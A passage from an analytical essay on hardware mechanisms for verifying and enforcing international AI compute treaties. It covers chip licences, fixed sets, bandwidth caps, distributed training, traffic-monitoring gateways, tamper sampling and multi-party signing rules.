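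Petrie recommends licences that last long enough (days, for example) to restore communications, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Early renewal would also help. If each chip renewed a 14-day licence every week, an outage of less than a week would not stop any chips, and a deliberate cut-off would still stop them all within 14 days. The owner of the ten thousand chips could complete about 36% of the forbidden run in that time.

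These calculations assume that the chips run continuously. Petrie's licences measure use instead of calendar time, so an owner who expected a cut-off could save some allowance for later. In the firmware version, the owner could store unused licences. To discourage this, Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving a signed report showing that the chip has used its old ones.

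### What a licence can prevent

A signed report can expose a violation, but someone must then make the violator stop. Petrie and colleagues point out that threatening punishment may not work against terrorists who don't care about it or powerful states that can resist it. A chip whose licence expires stops working even if its owner isn't deterred by punishment.

This makes a large difference for missing chips, meaning declared chips that stop reporting and that their owner says were lost, broken or stolen. A rival with a licence-issuing key can refuse further licences for those chips without finding out whether the owner is lying. If the owner still has the chips, they will soon stop working, while an honest owner loses nothing. Petrie makes the same point about chips that a regulator finds missing in a random inspection.

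For this to work, the authoriser has to know which chip each request comes from. In the embedded design, a random number alone doesn't identify the chip. An owner could pass off a request from a hidden chip as one from a declared chip that had broken down. The chip's signature on the request would prevent this, so a licensing system would still benefit from attestation.

Licences also have no effect on chips built without the mechanism. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that a significant share of the world's computing capacity will stay outside any hardware regime for a long transition period, because older data-centre chips will remain in use. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unrestricted ones.

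### Theft, coercion and political leverage

A thief who copied the licence-issuing key could keep chips running but could not switch them off, so the theft would mainly help an owner who wanted to escape the limits. With a stolen stop-command key, a thief could try to shut down all of the owner's chips.

The public keys in Petrie's embedded design are permanent, which prevents anyone from substituting a false key but also makes it hard to recover from the theft of a private key. Affected chips would accept forged licences for the rest of their working lives. Petrie recommends specialised hardware for storing the private keys, joint signing by independent parties and different keys for different batches of chips. With a million chips in 20 batches, and each batch's private key in a separate vault, one theft would still free 50,000 chips, five times as many as in the training example. In the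 firmware version, an update could replace the public key, but an owner who had the stolen private key would have no reason to install it.

If an attacker instead destroyed every copy of the private key, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie sensibly proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives attackers another copy to steal.

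The hardware could fail too. Baker and colleagues observe that most AI chips appear to be designed without important security practices, such as testing by outside experts, and that millions of chips might need replacing if their security features are flawed. Thousands of blocks defend well against an owner who alters circuits one at a time, but they do little against a design error that every block shares, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip. His main adversary is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case, but a treaty between rivals should plan for that case.

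Petrie's paper offers much less protection against coercion, because it does not cover who decides on licences or how. If Washington held the licence-issuing key for chips in Chinese data centres and then quarrelled with Beijing over tariffs, it could apply pressure just by announcing that renewals were under review. Banks and hospitals that used the chips would start to worry before any chip stopped. The chips would respond to a missing licence in the same way whether Washington was punishing a violation or trying to win a trade dispute.

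According to Ansari, the main objection to remote disablement is that it creates a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable. NVIDIA also publicly opposes kill switches. A common reply is that several governments should have to act together, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Requiring more signatures on each licence can also give more governments the power to block it.

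Petrie and colleagues propose another safeguard, a baseline ruleset that always lets an unlicensed chip do certain work. The chip might, for example, be allowed to run in a small cluster, or to run models that the parties had approved as safe. This seems a better answer to coercion, because it limits the harm a hostile key holder can do. A hospital could keep using an approved model even if the rival refused all further licences. But Petrie and colleagues warn that it would be hard to force owners to install fixes to the baseline, so a loophole might stay open as long as the chips were in use.

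Longer licences also give some protection. With 90-day licences, an innocent state would have time to negotiate, find other chips or move its essential services before most of the fleet shut down, but a guilty state could use the same time to finish its training run.

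## Can a chip enforce a few treaty rules and nothing else?

A government that would never let a rival license its chips might still accept a limit that neither side can change. In a fixed-function design, the two states agree on a rule before the factory makes the chips, and the hardware enforces it for as long as the chips last. The rule has to be based on something a circuit can count, such as the chips it exchanges data with, the bits passing through a port or the operations it performs. It cannot depend on whether a model is dangerous, because assessing that takes judgement.

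### Fixed sets

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Developers currently train their largest models on thousands of closely connected chips, so a small fixed set is of little use for training them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* outlines a design in which the manufacturer authorises each chip to connect only with the others in its group. A hardware root of trust protects these connections, and the chips disable themselves if they detect altered firmware or an extra member.

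Suppose a fixed set contains sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the set performs 16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷, or about 2 × 10²³, operations a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the set about 500 years.

Chips from 2026 are several times faster, and their speed depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. The two 2026 speeds in the table are assumed round numbers.

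| Chip | Useful operations per second, each | Operations per year, sixteen chips | Years for a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²³ | 500 |
| 2026 chip | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 2026 chip, less precise arithmetic | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 20 |

A treaty that limited groups to sixteen chips would become looser with each new, faster generation of chips. Negotiators would do better to limit a group's combined speed, which would then determine how many chips it could contain.

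These figures also assume that each group works alone. If 500 groups of H100s could cooperate perfectly, their 8,000 chips would finish the run in a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that an owner could link the groups by compromising only a few devices, which would pass averaged training updates from group to group. Data could also take a slower route through the host computer's processor. Encrypting everything that leaves a chip would help, because devices outside the group would lack the keys to read it. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the host, but would probably need more for its fast links to other GPUs.

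The same paper proposes an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and connects to no more than a set number of them, and a regulator can change that number. This would be easier to adapt as technology changes, but the design is enforcement-capable because a regulator could break up every cluster in the country by lowering the cap to one.

### Bandwidth caps

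Scher and Thiergart propose 128-chip groups, which adapt the fixed set to chips already in use. Special network equipment gives each group's outside link a fast and a slow setting, and security cameras can monitor the setting between inspections.

Scher and Thiergart derive the slow setting from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In conventional training, each group computes a correction for every parameter, called a gradient, and shares it with the other groups after each batch of data. At two bytes per gradient, each group sends and receives about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When running the finished model, a group that reads 40,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at 17 bits each, needs only 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

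They then assume that a determined cheat could compress the gradients a hundredfold and share them a hundred times less often, which would cut the bandwidth he needs to 13.1 megabytes a second. They set the cap roughly a hundred times lower, at 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. Ordinary text would fit within that limit, but the cheat's training run would slow down about a hundredfold.

The cap would cause some trouble for honest owners. Loading Llama through it would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that generate images or video might not fit under the cap at all. Inspectors would also need to block hidden radio links, since a link running at 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for distributed training. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure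 that blocks radio signals.

### Compute ceilings

A treaty could also limit the total number of operations used to train one model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes ways to pause AI development worldwide, describes chips that halt automatically after a set number of operations. A simple lifetime allowance for each chip would count running a chatbot the same as training, and would eventually stop both.

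To enforce a ceiling on the computation used for each model, the chips must track where results came from. The paper takes a scheme from Petrie and colleagues in which each guarantee processor attaches a receipt to the results it passes on, recording how much computation produced them. If three groups each spent 4 × 10²⁴ operations on parts of one model, the combined receipt would show 1.2 × 10²⁵, and chips with a ceiling of 10²⁵ would not continue.

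The owner might then remove the model from the governed chips, discard the receipt and load the model again as new. To prevent this, a chip would have to refuse every model without a receipt, including models made before the treaty, or accept a list of exceptions. Somebody would have to approve that list, which would bring back the discretion that a fixed rule was meant to remove. A simpler ceiling that counts only what each chip does would miss a large training run split into small ones, as would the per-chip counters described earlier.

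### Silicon, locked firmware and cables

A rule is hardest to change when it is built into the silicon. A designer might give a chip only enough fast ports for fifteen neighbouring chips, or add a circuit that checks each neighbour's identity against a list fixed at the factory. Nobody can loosen or tighten such a rule without physically altering the chip.

A manufacturer could instead write the rule into firmware and then lock it, for example by blowing a fuse that makes the chip reject later versions. This is quicker than designing new circuits and might work on existing chips. But the lock may have a flaw, and if a firmware signing key still works afterward, its holder can undo the rule. Locking all the firmware would also prevent ordinary security fixes, so it would be wiser to lock only the small part that enforces the treaty.

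Another advantage of silicon is that inspectors can check it once, before the chips go into service. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test perhaps one finished flexHEG device in a thousand and examine its chip with detailed imaging. They calculate that if a cheat slipped in 1,000 altered devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance exceeds 99%. Sampling would work best against cheating on the scale needed for a large training run, and would probably miss the handful of altered devices that could form a bridge between groups.

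Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth cap relies on cables and switches rather than a fixed-function chip. They count this flexibility as a strength because the parties can adjust the cap if training methods change, but also as a weakness because a government that leaves the treaty can remove the cap by swapping the equipment.

| Design | Where the rule sits | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap in the data centre | Network equipment | Under two years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
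| Fixed set or bandwidth cap on the chip | Circuits or firmware | Probably several years, according to *Toward a Global Regime* |
| Compute ceiling for each model | Guarantee processor | Several years of research, according to *Toward a Global Regime* |

### Training across many small groups

All the limits on networking depend on separated groups of chips training badly together. Researchers have been working to overcome this problem, mostly for commercial reasons such as using several data centres at once.

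Their best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each group receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data, and trains alone for a set number of steps, often 100 or 500. It then sends back the changes to its parameters. The system averages the changes from all the groups, uses the average to update the shared model and sends the result to each group. With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups communicate 500 times less often than in conventional training, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the changes combine less well.

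A 2025 version sends the model in fragments, which also reduces peak demand on the network. *Toward a Global Regime* cites it as achieving comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that training previously required, and concludes that fixed sets may quickly lose their value.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a training method in which groups of chips don't have to wait for one another. A central program collects updates once a minimum number of groups have reported, and continues without the rest. The Google team reports quality comparable to conventional training. They also simulated hardware failures on 2.4 million chips. A conventional run that could drop its failed chips spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for sixteen independent groups. Treaty inspectors who closed one site in a hidden network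 might therefore barely slow a run that used this method.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that was trained across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second and matched one trained in a single data centre. Ansari notes that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied its reporting rule for cloud companies to clusters with networks faster than 100 gigabits a second. A fixed rule based on that threshold would already be out of date.

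But 2 gigabits a second is 2,000 times the 1-megabit cap that Scher and Thiergart propose. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports results for eight workers on slower, 100-megabit links. Standard DiLoCo kept the processors busy 36% of the time when the workers synchronised every 100 steps and 85% when they synchronised every 1,000. The less frequent synchronisation also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2. At 1 megabit, if nothing else changed, the processors would be busy only about 5% of the time even with 1,000 steps between exchanges. The paper's own method reduces the waiting by letting workers train while they communicate, but the same data still has to cross the link.

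Scher and Thiergart's example has the same limit. Even after hundredfold compression, one update to Llama is 8.1 gigabytes and takes 18 hours to send under the cap. A group would complete more than 10,000 training steps in that time, at least ten times as many as in the tests above.

A large model may also not fit in a small group's memory. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so sixteen H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes between them, can hold about 80 billion parameters. An owner could split a larger model's layers among several groups, but the groups would then have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method could process about 1,250 tokens a second under their cap, even with generous compression. Llama's actual training was about 2,000 times faster.

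The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. *Toward a Global Regime* is right that recent methods defeat a loose limit, such as a ban on the fastest cables. Scher and Thiergart doubt that better distributed training will ever close the gap between gradients and tokens, and the 2026 results are consistent with that. However, nobody in these tests was trying to evade a 1-megabit cap. The tests also don't show how well hundreds of tiny groups would train together. The Google simulation stopped at sixteen groups, and a year-long run of 10²⁶ operations would need 500 groups of sixteen H100s.

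### Inference and reinforcement learning

A more serious problem is that the cap has to let text through, because the treaty is supposed to allow inference, the everyday use of finished models. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that training could one day consist mostly of inference, if developers spend most of their computation on having one model write material for another to learn from. Capped groups could produce all of that material.

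The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The attempts are inference, so if they account for 90% of a run of 10²⁶ operations, an owner could spread that 90% over any number of capped groups and collect the results as text. The remaining 10²⁵ operations, which update the parameters, would take one group of sixteen 2026 chips ten years at the lower speed in the earlier table. If the attempts were 99% of the run, the updates would take one year.

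The groups making the attempts would need fresh copies of the model as it improved. The cap alone would make sending these copies very slow, but the fast setting that opens every 48 hours would let an owner replace the whole model each time. Whether reinforcement learning works well with a model up to two days old depends on the task.

Inspectors could close this gap by checking which model an owner loads during each fast period. But a fixed circuit can't distinguish an approved model from a newly trained one unless somebody supplies a signed list of approved models, and whoever signs that list would decide which models the rival may run.

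### A rule nobody can change

A fixed rule is appealing because a trade dispute cannot affect it. If relations between Washington and Beijing collapsed, sixteen-chip groups in both countries would keep working as before. Neither government could threaten to withhold a renewal, and there would be no key worth stealing.

For the same reason, nobody could correct a mistake. An owner who found a way around the rule could use it until the last affected chip wore out. Scher and Thiergart expect setting the right bandwidth limits to be an ongoing process, which is hard to reconcile with a limit fixed in silicon.

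Even a flawless rule would become less effective over time, because the amount of hardware needed to develop a given dangerous capability falls as chips and algorithms improve (CNAS, 2024). If better algorithms halved the necessary computation each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. One group of sixteen H100s would then need 16 years instead of 500, and a group of the slower 2026 chips would need only about three.

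A rule that limits chips to a fixed group can also become too strict as chips fail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that chips and network equipment fail often enough in large clusters that owners must be able to swap them, and asks whether a fixed set can accept replacements securely. If 3% of chips failed permanently each year, 39% of sixteen-chip groups would lose at least one chip in the first year and 91% would within five years. A group could keep running with fewer chips, but a large model might no longer fit in its memory. Storing Llama 405B's parameters at two bytes each takes at least eleven H100s.

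Rapid growth makes these problems less severe. The parties can put a better rule into each new generation of chips if they can still agree on one. If a country's computing capacity doubles every year, chips more than three years old provide at most an eighth of it. A flawed rule would then matter mainly for a few years, although that may be long enough for a dangerous training run.

### Ratchets, baselines and limits on future rules

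Aarne and Petrie's discussion of updatable rulesets includes three compromises: ratchets, a baseline ruleset and rules about future rules. Each lets the parties make some changes later but prevents others.

A ratchet allows a rule to change in only one direction. To protect an owner against coercion, the ratchet should only let the rule loosen. A chip might leave the factory with a group limit of 16 and four unblown fuses. Blowing a fuse, which would require the approval of the agreed parties, would double the limit. After two approvals the limit would be 64, and no later government could bring it back to 16, because nobody can restore a blown fuse.

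Such a ratchet can't tighten limits to account for better algorithms or close a loophole. Negotiators would have to start with a stricter rule than they needed and relax it as they gained confidence. Each side would have some leverage because it could withhold the next relaxation, but it couldn't take away anything the other already had. Setting an automatic date for each relaxation would remove even this leverage, and the chip would then need a secure clock that its owner couldn't set forward.

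Electronic fuses and rollback protection already provide the parts for a simple numerical ratchet. Comparing two complicated rulesets is much harder, because the new one may allow some jobs that the old one refused and refuse others that the old one allowed. A general ratchet would also depend on the guarantee processor, which is still at the research stage.

Aarne and Petrie call the baseline ruleset, the safeguard against coercion discussed earlier, a "Fallback and Bill of Rights". Sixteen chips would make a useful baseline, since sixteen GPUs running Llama 405B could process about 5,000 input tokens a second or generate about 1,000 output tokens a second, according to figures Scher and Thiergart take from Meta.

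The chip must use circuits or permanently locked code to check the baseline before it checks any licence or updatable rule. Otherwise a new ruleset could remove the baseline. A baseline based on group size needs little beyond a working fixed set, so it should be ready at about the same time. One that permits only approved models would take longer, because the chip must recognise those models reliably. A cheat will always be able to do at least what the baseline permits. If sixteen-chip groups can generate useful attempts for reinforcement learning, no later agreement could stop chips already sold from being used that way.

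Letting the parties tighten limits but never loosen them is less dangerous with a baseline in place. They could lower a group limit from 256 to 128 and then to 64 as algorithms improved, but never below 16. An owner would know the strictest possible limit when he bought the chips, though a hostile majority of approvers could still impose it early.

The parties could go further and set irreversible limits on the kinds of rule they can add later. A chip might reject any ruleset that names a particular owner, applies only in one country or demands a copy of a model. Numerical limits are straightforward to check, and a small circuit could enforce a minimum or a maximum. Broad principles such as equal treatment are harder to check because a rule can single out one side without naming it. If only Chinese developers used a certain number format, a ban on that format would formally apply to everyone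 but stop only Chinese training runs.

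## Can a reporting key be kept from becoming a control key?

A rival who can only check reports has no direct way to slow or stop a chip. But a chip that signs reports already has most of the parts of a licensing system, including a unique identity, protected firmware and a way to send messages to an outsider. Baker and colleagues describe the remaining step, which is to make chips slow themselves down unless the rival regularly confirms, after checking their reports, that they are complying. The rival could then slow the chips by withholding confirmation.

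Before signing an attestation-only deal, a state would want to know how easily the other side could later turn a reporting key into a control key. The other side could do this through firmware, certificates or conditions attached to trade. Engineers can do a lot to block the use of firmware and certificates, but very little about trade conditions.

### From a report to a lock

Whoever holds the firmware signing key can approve code that adds a licence requirement to an existing chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each new licence could be issued only after auditors receive evidence of compliance, which would turn reporting into a means of control. This route is technical because the chip itself would enforce the new condition.

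The owner would still have to install the update. A scheme that only collects reports can leave that choice to the owner, since each report shows which set of rules it covers. But an owner who refused every update would miss security fixes. Compiled firmware is hard to inspect, so a routine fix could contain a lock that stays dormant for a year. Petrie and Aarne warn of sabotage triggered by a signal or timer, and of subtler changes that make a chip produce unpredictable errors.

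The holder of the certifying key can refuse to certify a new chip and can revoke an existing chip's certificate. A chip with a revoked certificate keeps computing, so the damage depends on who acts on the failed check.

A reporting key can become a control key if other machines check it before sending data to a chip. In Petrie and Aarne's design for encrypted clusters, each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it wants to send data to. It can get them from an outside governance system or from a local table, which would usually come from the manufacturer. A chip without a listed key can't receive the data. Someone who controlled the list could therefore isolate every chip in a ten-thousand-chip cluster without holding a licence-issuing key. If the certificates for the listed keys also expired every 90 days, they would work much like 90-day licences.

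In other cases, the link between reporting and control is political. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes a regime in which owners power off any hardware that inspectors cannot verify. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the same measure as a last resort for states that don't trust chip monitoring, and says it would also end the economic benefits of running the chips. Under such a rule, a rival could revoke the certificates of sound chips, call them unverifiable and demand that their owner switch them off. The owner could refuse, but would then seem to be the side breaking the treaty.

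Trade conditions are entirely political. A seller or a government can require good reports before allowing firmware updates, cloud contracts or new chips. Aarne and Petrie list blocked chip sales among the punishments that could make owners comply, since verification cannot physically prevent a violation. To that extent, such pressure is how a reporting system is supposed to work. It becomes an abuse when the rival applies it to an owner who has kept to the deal.

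Blocking sales can do as much harm as throttling chips, but more slowly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the world's installed NVIDIA computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year. If a country's computing power had been growing at that rate and its supply was cut off, it would have 43% of the computing power it expected after one year and 19% after two, even with every chip it owned still running at full speed. NVIDIA's plan to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds is an early example of a seller making reports mandatory, though the reports themselves cannot stop a chip.

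A treaty could forbid either side from blocking sales over a failed report until both had investigated, but a government that wanted to block sales could give another reason.

### Keeping the keys apart

The simplest technical protection is to give each kind of key its own hierarchy, with one root key to certify the chips' reporting keys and another to approve firmware. The chip would accept signatures from each hierarchy for one purpose only, so a rival who held the reporting root could not use it to authorize an update or a stop command.

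This separation lasts only as long as the code that enforces it stays unchanged. In Petrie and Aarne's update scheme, an update can change who may approve later updates. If the rules about keys are stored in ordinary firmware, the holder of the firmware signing key could quickly merge the two key hierarchies by signing an update. To prevent this, the rules and the public keys they refer to would have to be stored in permanent memory.

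Revocation is easier to limit. A certificate is a signed file whose signature stays valid even if the manufacturer later revokes it, so revocation works only if the people checking the certificate also consult a list of cancelled ones. Each state could keep a copy of every certificate when the chips arrive, and the treaty could require inspectors to ignore a revocation until both sides accept the reason for it, such as a stolen key. The certificates would also need to last as long as the chips. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA already supports attestation checks in isolated data centres, which have no access to an online list.

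For a multilateral scheme, they suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own table of device keys, so that others can compare them. The deal would have to say what happens when the tables differ. If a chip had to appear in both states' tables, either state could exclude it by deleting an entry. If one table were enough, either state could add a fake device. A sensible compromise would require both states to approve every addition and deletion. That would protect chips already in service, but either state could still keep new ones out.

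The firmware needs a similar rule. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, the guarantee processor computes a hash of the proposed update, counts the valid signatures on it from different authorised parties, and rejects the update if there are too few. If the chip required signatures from both Washington and Beijing, neither could add a lock alone, but either could delay a security fix. Current NVIDIA GPUs require only NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA could add a second check through an ordinary update, but it could remove the check the same way, so a dependable version would probably need new chips.

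Baker and colleagues suggest a way to get some of the benefits of licences without giving the rival a veto. The owner would keep a small, known group of chips that approve licence requests, and the rival would monitor all communication with that group. A hidden data centre would still need licences, so its requests would reveal it. But the rival could not refuse those requests, because the owner would hold the signing keys. An attack on the approving chips could stop the whole fleet, so Baker and colleagues recommend storing backups in highly secure places.

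This arrangement separates the power to monitor chips from the power to block their use more cleanly than most. Its weakness is that every chip would contain a working mechanism for blocking its use. A malicious firmware update could replace the owner's public key with the rival's unless the owner's key was stored in permanent memory.

### Monitors with no off-switch

A state that distrusts rules about keys could insist on hardware with no means of stopping the chip. This would exclude some otherwise attractive designs, such as Petrie's embedded security blocks. Petrie suggests that the blocks could also support a verifiable record of a chip's activity, but they perform functions the chip needs, so they could stop it even if the treaty permitted their use only for records.

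The same problem affects the strongest version of the flexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. It sits on the accelerator's data path, so it can reliably observe the work and block any of it. They mention an easier version that only reads a buffer, where data is stored temporarily on its way through. Other options include a plug-in card that reads the accelerator's memory and a device that measures its power use.

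A monitor separate from the chip, such as a plug-in card, is less of a threat to the owner but easier for the owner to deceive. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to feed false data to a plug-in card, because the data passes through several other components first. NVIDIA's current Confidential Computing mode also blocks such cards from reading memory. A connection that lets a card read memory directly normally lets it write as well, so the chip would have to enforce a read-only rule.

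Monitors entirely outside the chip avoid some of these difficulties. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that they might also cover older chips without built-in security features. A sensor clamped around a power cable can measure the current but cannot interrupt it. Baker and colleagues propose preventing hidden functions by using simple open designs that both sides vet, overseeing the devices' manufacture and taking apart a random sample. They would also keep the monitors off the internet so that the rival could not easily receive secrets from them or send them all a sabotage command at once.

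An inspector can learn little about what the chips did from power readings alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the inspector has a meter nobody can falsify. The reading still combines the site's overhead, the rate of computing and the energy used per operation, and the inspector never sees these separately. Suppose a small cluster draws 100 kilowatts and the owner attributes 40 of them to overhead. If the true overhead is 20, the chips have 80 kilowatts for computing instead of 60, so the owner can do a third more work than declared without changing the reading. The paper also points out that a meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran at all. Confirming that takes another check, such as running part of the work again.

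### Recording traffic without a shared processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent design for an outside monitor. A gateway would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would send the rival a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and the owner may later have to show what data produced any given hash. This is meant to make it infeasible to take the results of undeclared work out of the data centre.

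Outgoing data passes through the gateway as follows.

1. A component called the active warden overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that the owner could use to hide a message, such as arbitrary port numbers. It fills many of them with random numbers.
2. The random numbers come from a digital coin flip. The owner's device and the rival's each commit to a number before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two. If one reveals 1011 and the other 0110, the result has a 1 wherever they differ, giving 1101. Neither side can control the result.
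3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. A hash processor that the rival trusts computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only those hashes to the rival.
5. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that diverts some of the light in a fibre, gives the owner a copy of everything on the rival's line. The owner also controls the timing on that line, so the hash processor cannot signal secretly through delays, and a second splitter lets the rival check that the owner has not altered the hashes.
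6. Later, the rival picks hashes at random. The owner sends the matching records to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

This design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, because each side can watch what the other's equipment does. Random checks can also reveal misreporting without covering every record. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

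Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in Python but have not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, and a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times more. They point out that other researchers have built wardens that work at the higher speed, and that stock exchanges already use similar recording hardware.

Storage seems affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs and a separate hash for every token the models produce, the rival would have to store about 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes a year and the owner about 1,260 petabytes of data. Hard drives for the owner's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. But with one hash per token, the rival could read the models' answers by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens that a model can produce and looking for matches. Cankaya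 and colleagues recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, which would also greatly reduce the storage needed.

The largest remaining leak is in the models' answers. Repeating a computation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so the checking facility has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an owner could hide a message in them at a rate of about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would total 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the owner controls every answer. Software that gives identical results on every run could prevent most of the leak, and some AI developers already use it.

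The gateway also does not directly prevent forbidden work inside the data centre. It only makes the results hard to remove, and some results are very small. An owner could signal about 1,000 bits a day, enough for a sentence or two, by faking hardware failures at the normal rate. The design does not limit secret messages going in. It also assumes that no radio, power-line or heat signal escapes, so the site would need physical monitoring.

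The recording line gives the rival no means of control, but the traffic does pass through the warden. If somebody sabotaged the warden, the chips could keep computing but customers could not reach them. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the warden might insert false failures of its own to drown out an owner's signals. That would give a device meant only for checking a small power to disrupt service, and a cautious state should refuse that feature. The owner could also keep a bypass cable under a tamper-evident seal. Breaking the seal would restore service at once and show the rival that monitoring had stopped.

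### Building hardware that both sides can check

Most of these designs still need some hardware that neither side has secretly altered. Aarne and Petrie consider adapting an existing security chip or designing a new one jointly. Adapting one would be quicker, but commercial chips often face weaker attackers than chips used under a treaty would. In a joint project, engineers from each side would have to justify every design choice to the other, which makes it harder to hide a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

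Adapting an existing design may be enough for the guarantee processor's logic and software, which outsiders can check after the fact. Aarne and Petrie see a stronger case for a new joint design for the secure enclosure, because proving that a physical barrier has no hidden weakness is much harder. It is also hard to prove that a factory followed the design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which concluded that no single method of checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

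Random teardown, the sampling of finished devices described earlier, helps with the factory. Suppose inspectors test a fraction p of all devices and a cheat has altered n of them. The chance that any one altered device escapes the sample is 1 − p, and the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, the 63% mentioned earlier. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote describes the formula as the chance that inspectors sample none, but they use it correctly.)

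| Altered devices | Chance of catching one, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching one, testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Thorough testing destroys the devices because it includes triggering the self-disablement mechanism. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so testing 0.1% of a million chips would cost $30 million, and testing 1% would cost $300 million. Inspectors might save money by testing the monitor before it is attached to an accelerator.

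The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. If they recognise only half of the altered devices, the 63% falls to 39%. Sampling more devices will not make a flaw in the shared design stand out, because every device will have it.

Sampling also has to be random. Aarne and Petrie propose randomly assigning finished processors to testing sites and devices to customers, so that a cheater could not steer an altered batch to a friendly laboratory or buy it back.

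### Two processors, one from each bloc

If joint design fails, the two sides could fall back on the paired guarantee processors mentioned earlier, one made by each bloc. This works well for reporting because both processors read the same data and each signs a report. If the reports match, either state can believe them as long as it trusts its own processor. If they differ, the accelerator keeps running while inspectors replay the recorded data to find which processor is wrong. A dishonest maker could cause a false alarm but not stop the chip.

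Running the same job with several providers is a similar way to check the work itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that this requires only one provider to be honest, whereas a secure area on a chip requires trust in the chip's vendor. The providers' machines must give identical results, or innocent differences will look like cheating. Here too, a mismatch starts an investigation but does not affect the original chip.

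Enforcement is much harder to share, because the device has to either lock or keep running as soon as its processors disagree. If it locks, either maker can cause a lock with a rigged processor. If it keeps running, either maker can free its own side's chips by building a processor that approves everything. With only two processors, the designer has to accept one of these risks.

Accidental faults would also cause problems. If each processor had a 1% chance a year of developing a fault that changed its output, about 2% of devices would produce a mismatch each year. In a fleet of 100,000, that is about 2,000 devices a year that a reporting scheme would have to investigate and an enforcement scheme would lock.

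Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority. A single faulty or compromised processor could then neither lock nor unlock the device. If faults were independent, only about 30 devices in the fleet would have two faulty processors after a year. But whenever the American and Chinese processors gave different results on whether a chip was allowed to run, the maker of the third processor would decide.

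## How does the number of required signatures decide who can disable whom?

Two states can divide a key's power by having each chip count signatures. In sample code by Petrie and Aarne, the chip stores a list of n authorised signers and a number k. It checks each signature against the signer's public key and accepts the file once k different signers have validly signed it, which is called a k-of-n rule. The code is short, but choosing k is hard, because raising it makes it harder for a cheat to get permission but easier for a hostile rival to withhold it.

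### Who signs a licence

Suppose an American chip needs a new operating licence every 90 days and stops working without one. Washington and Beijing could choose among four signing rules.
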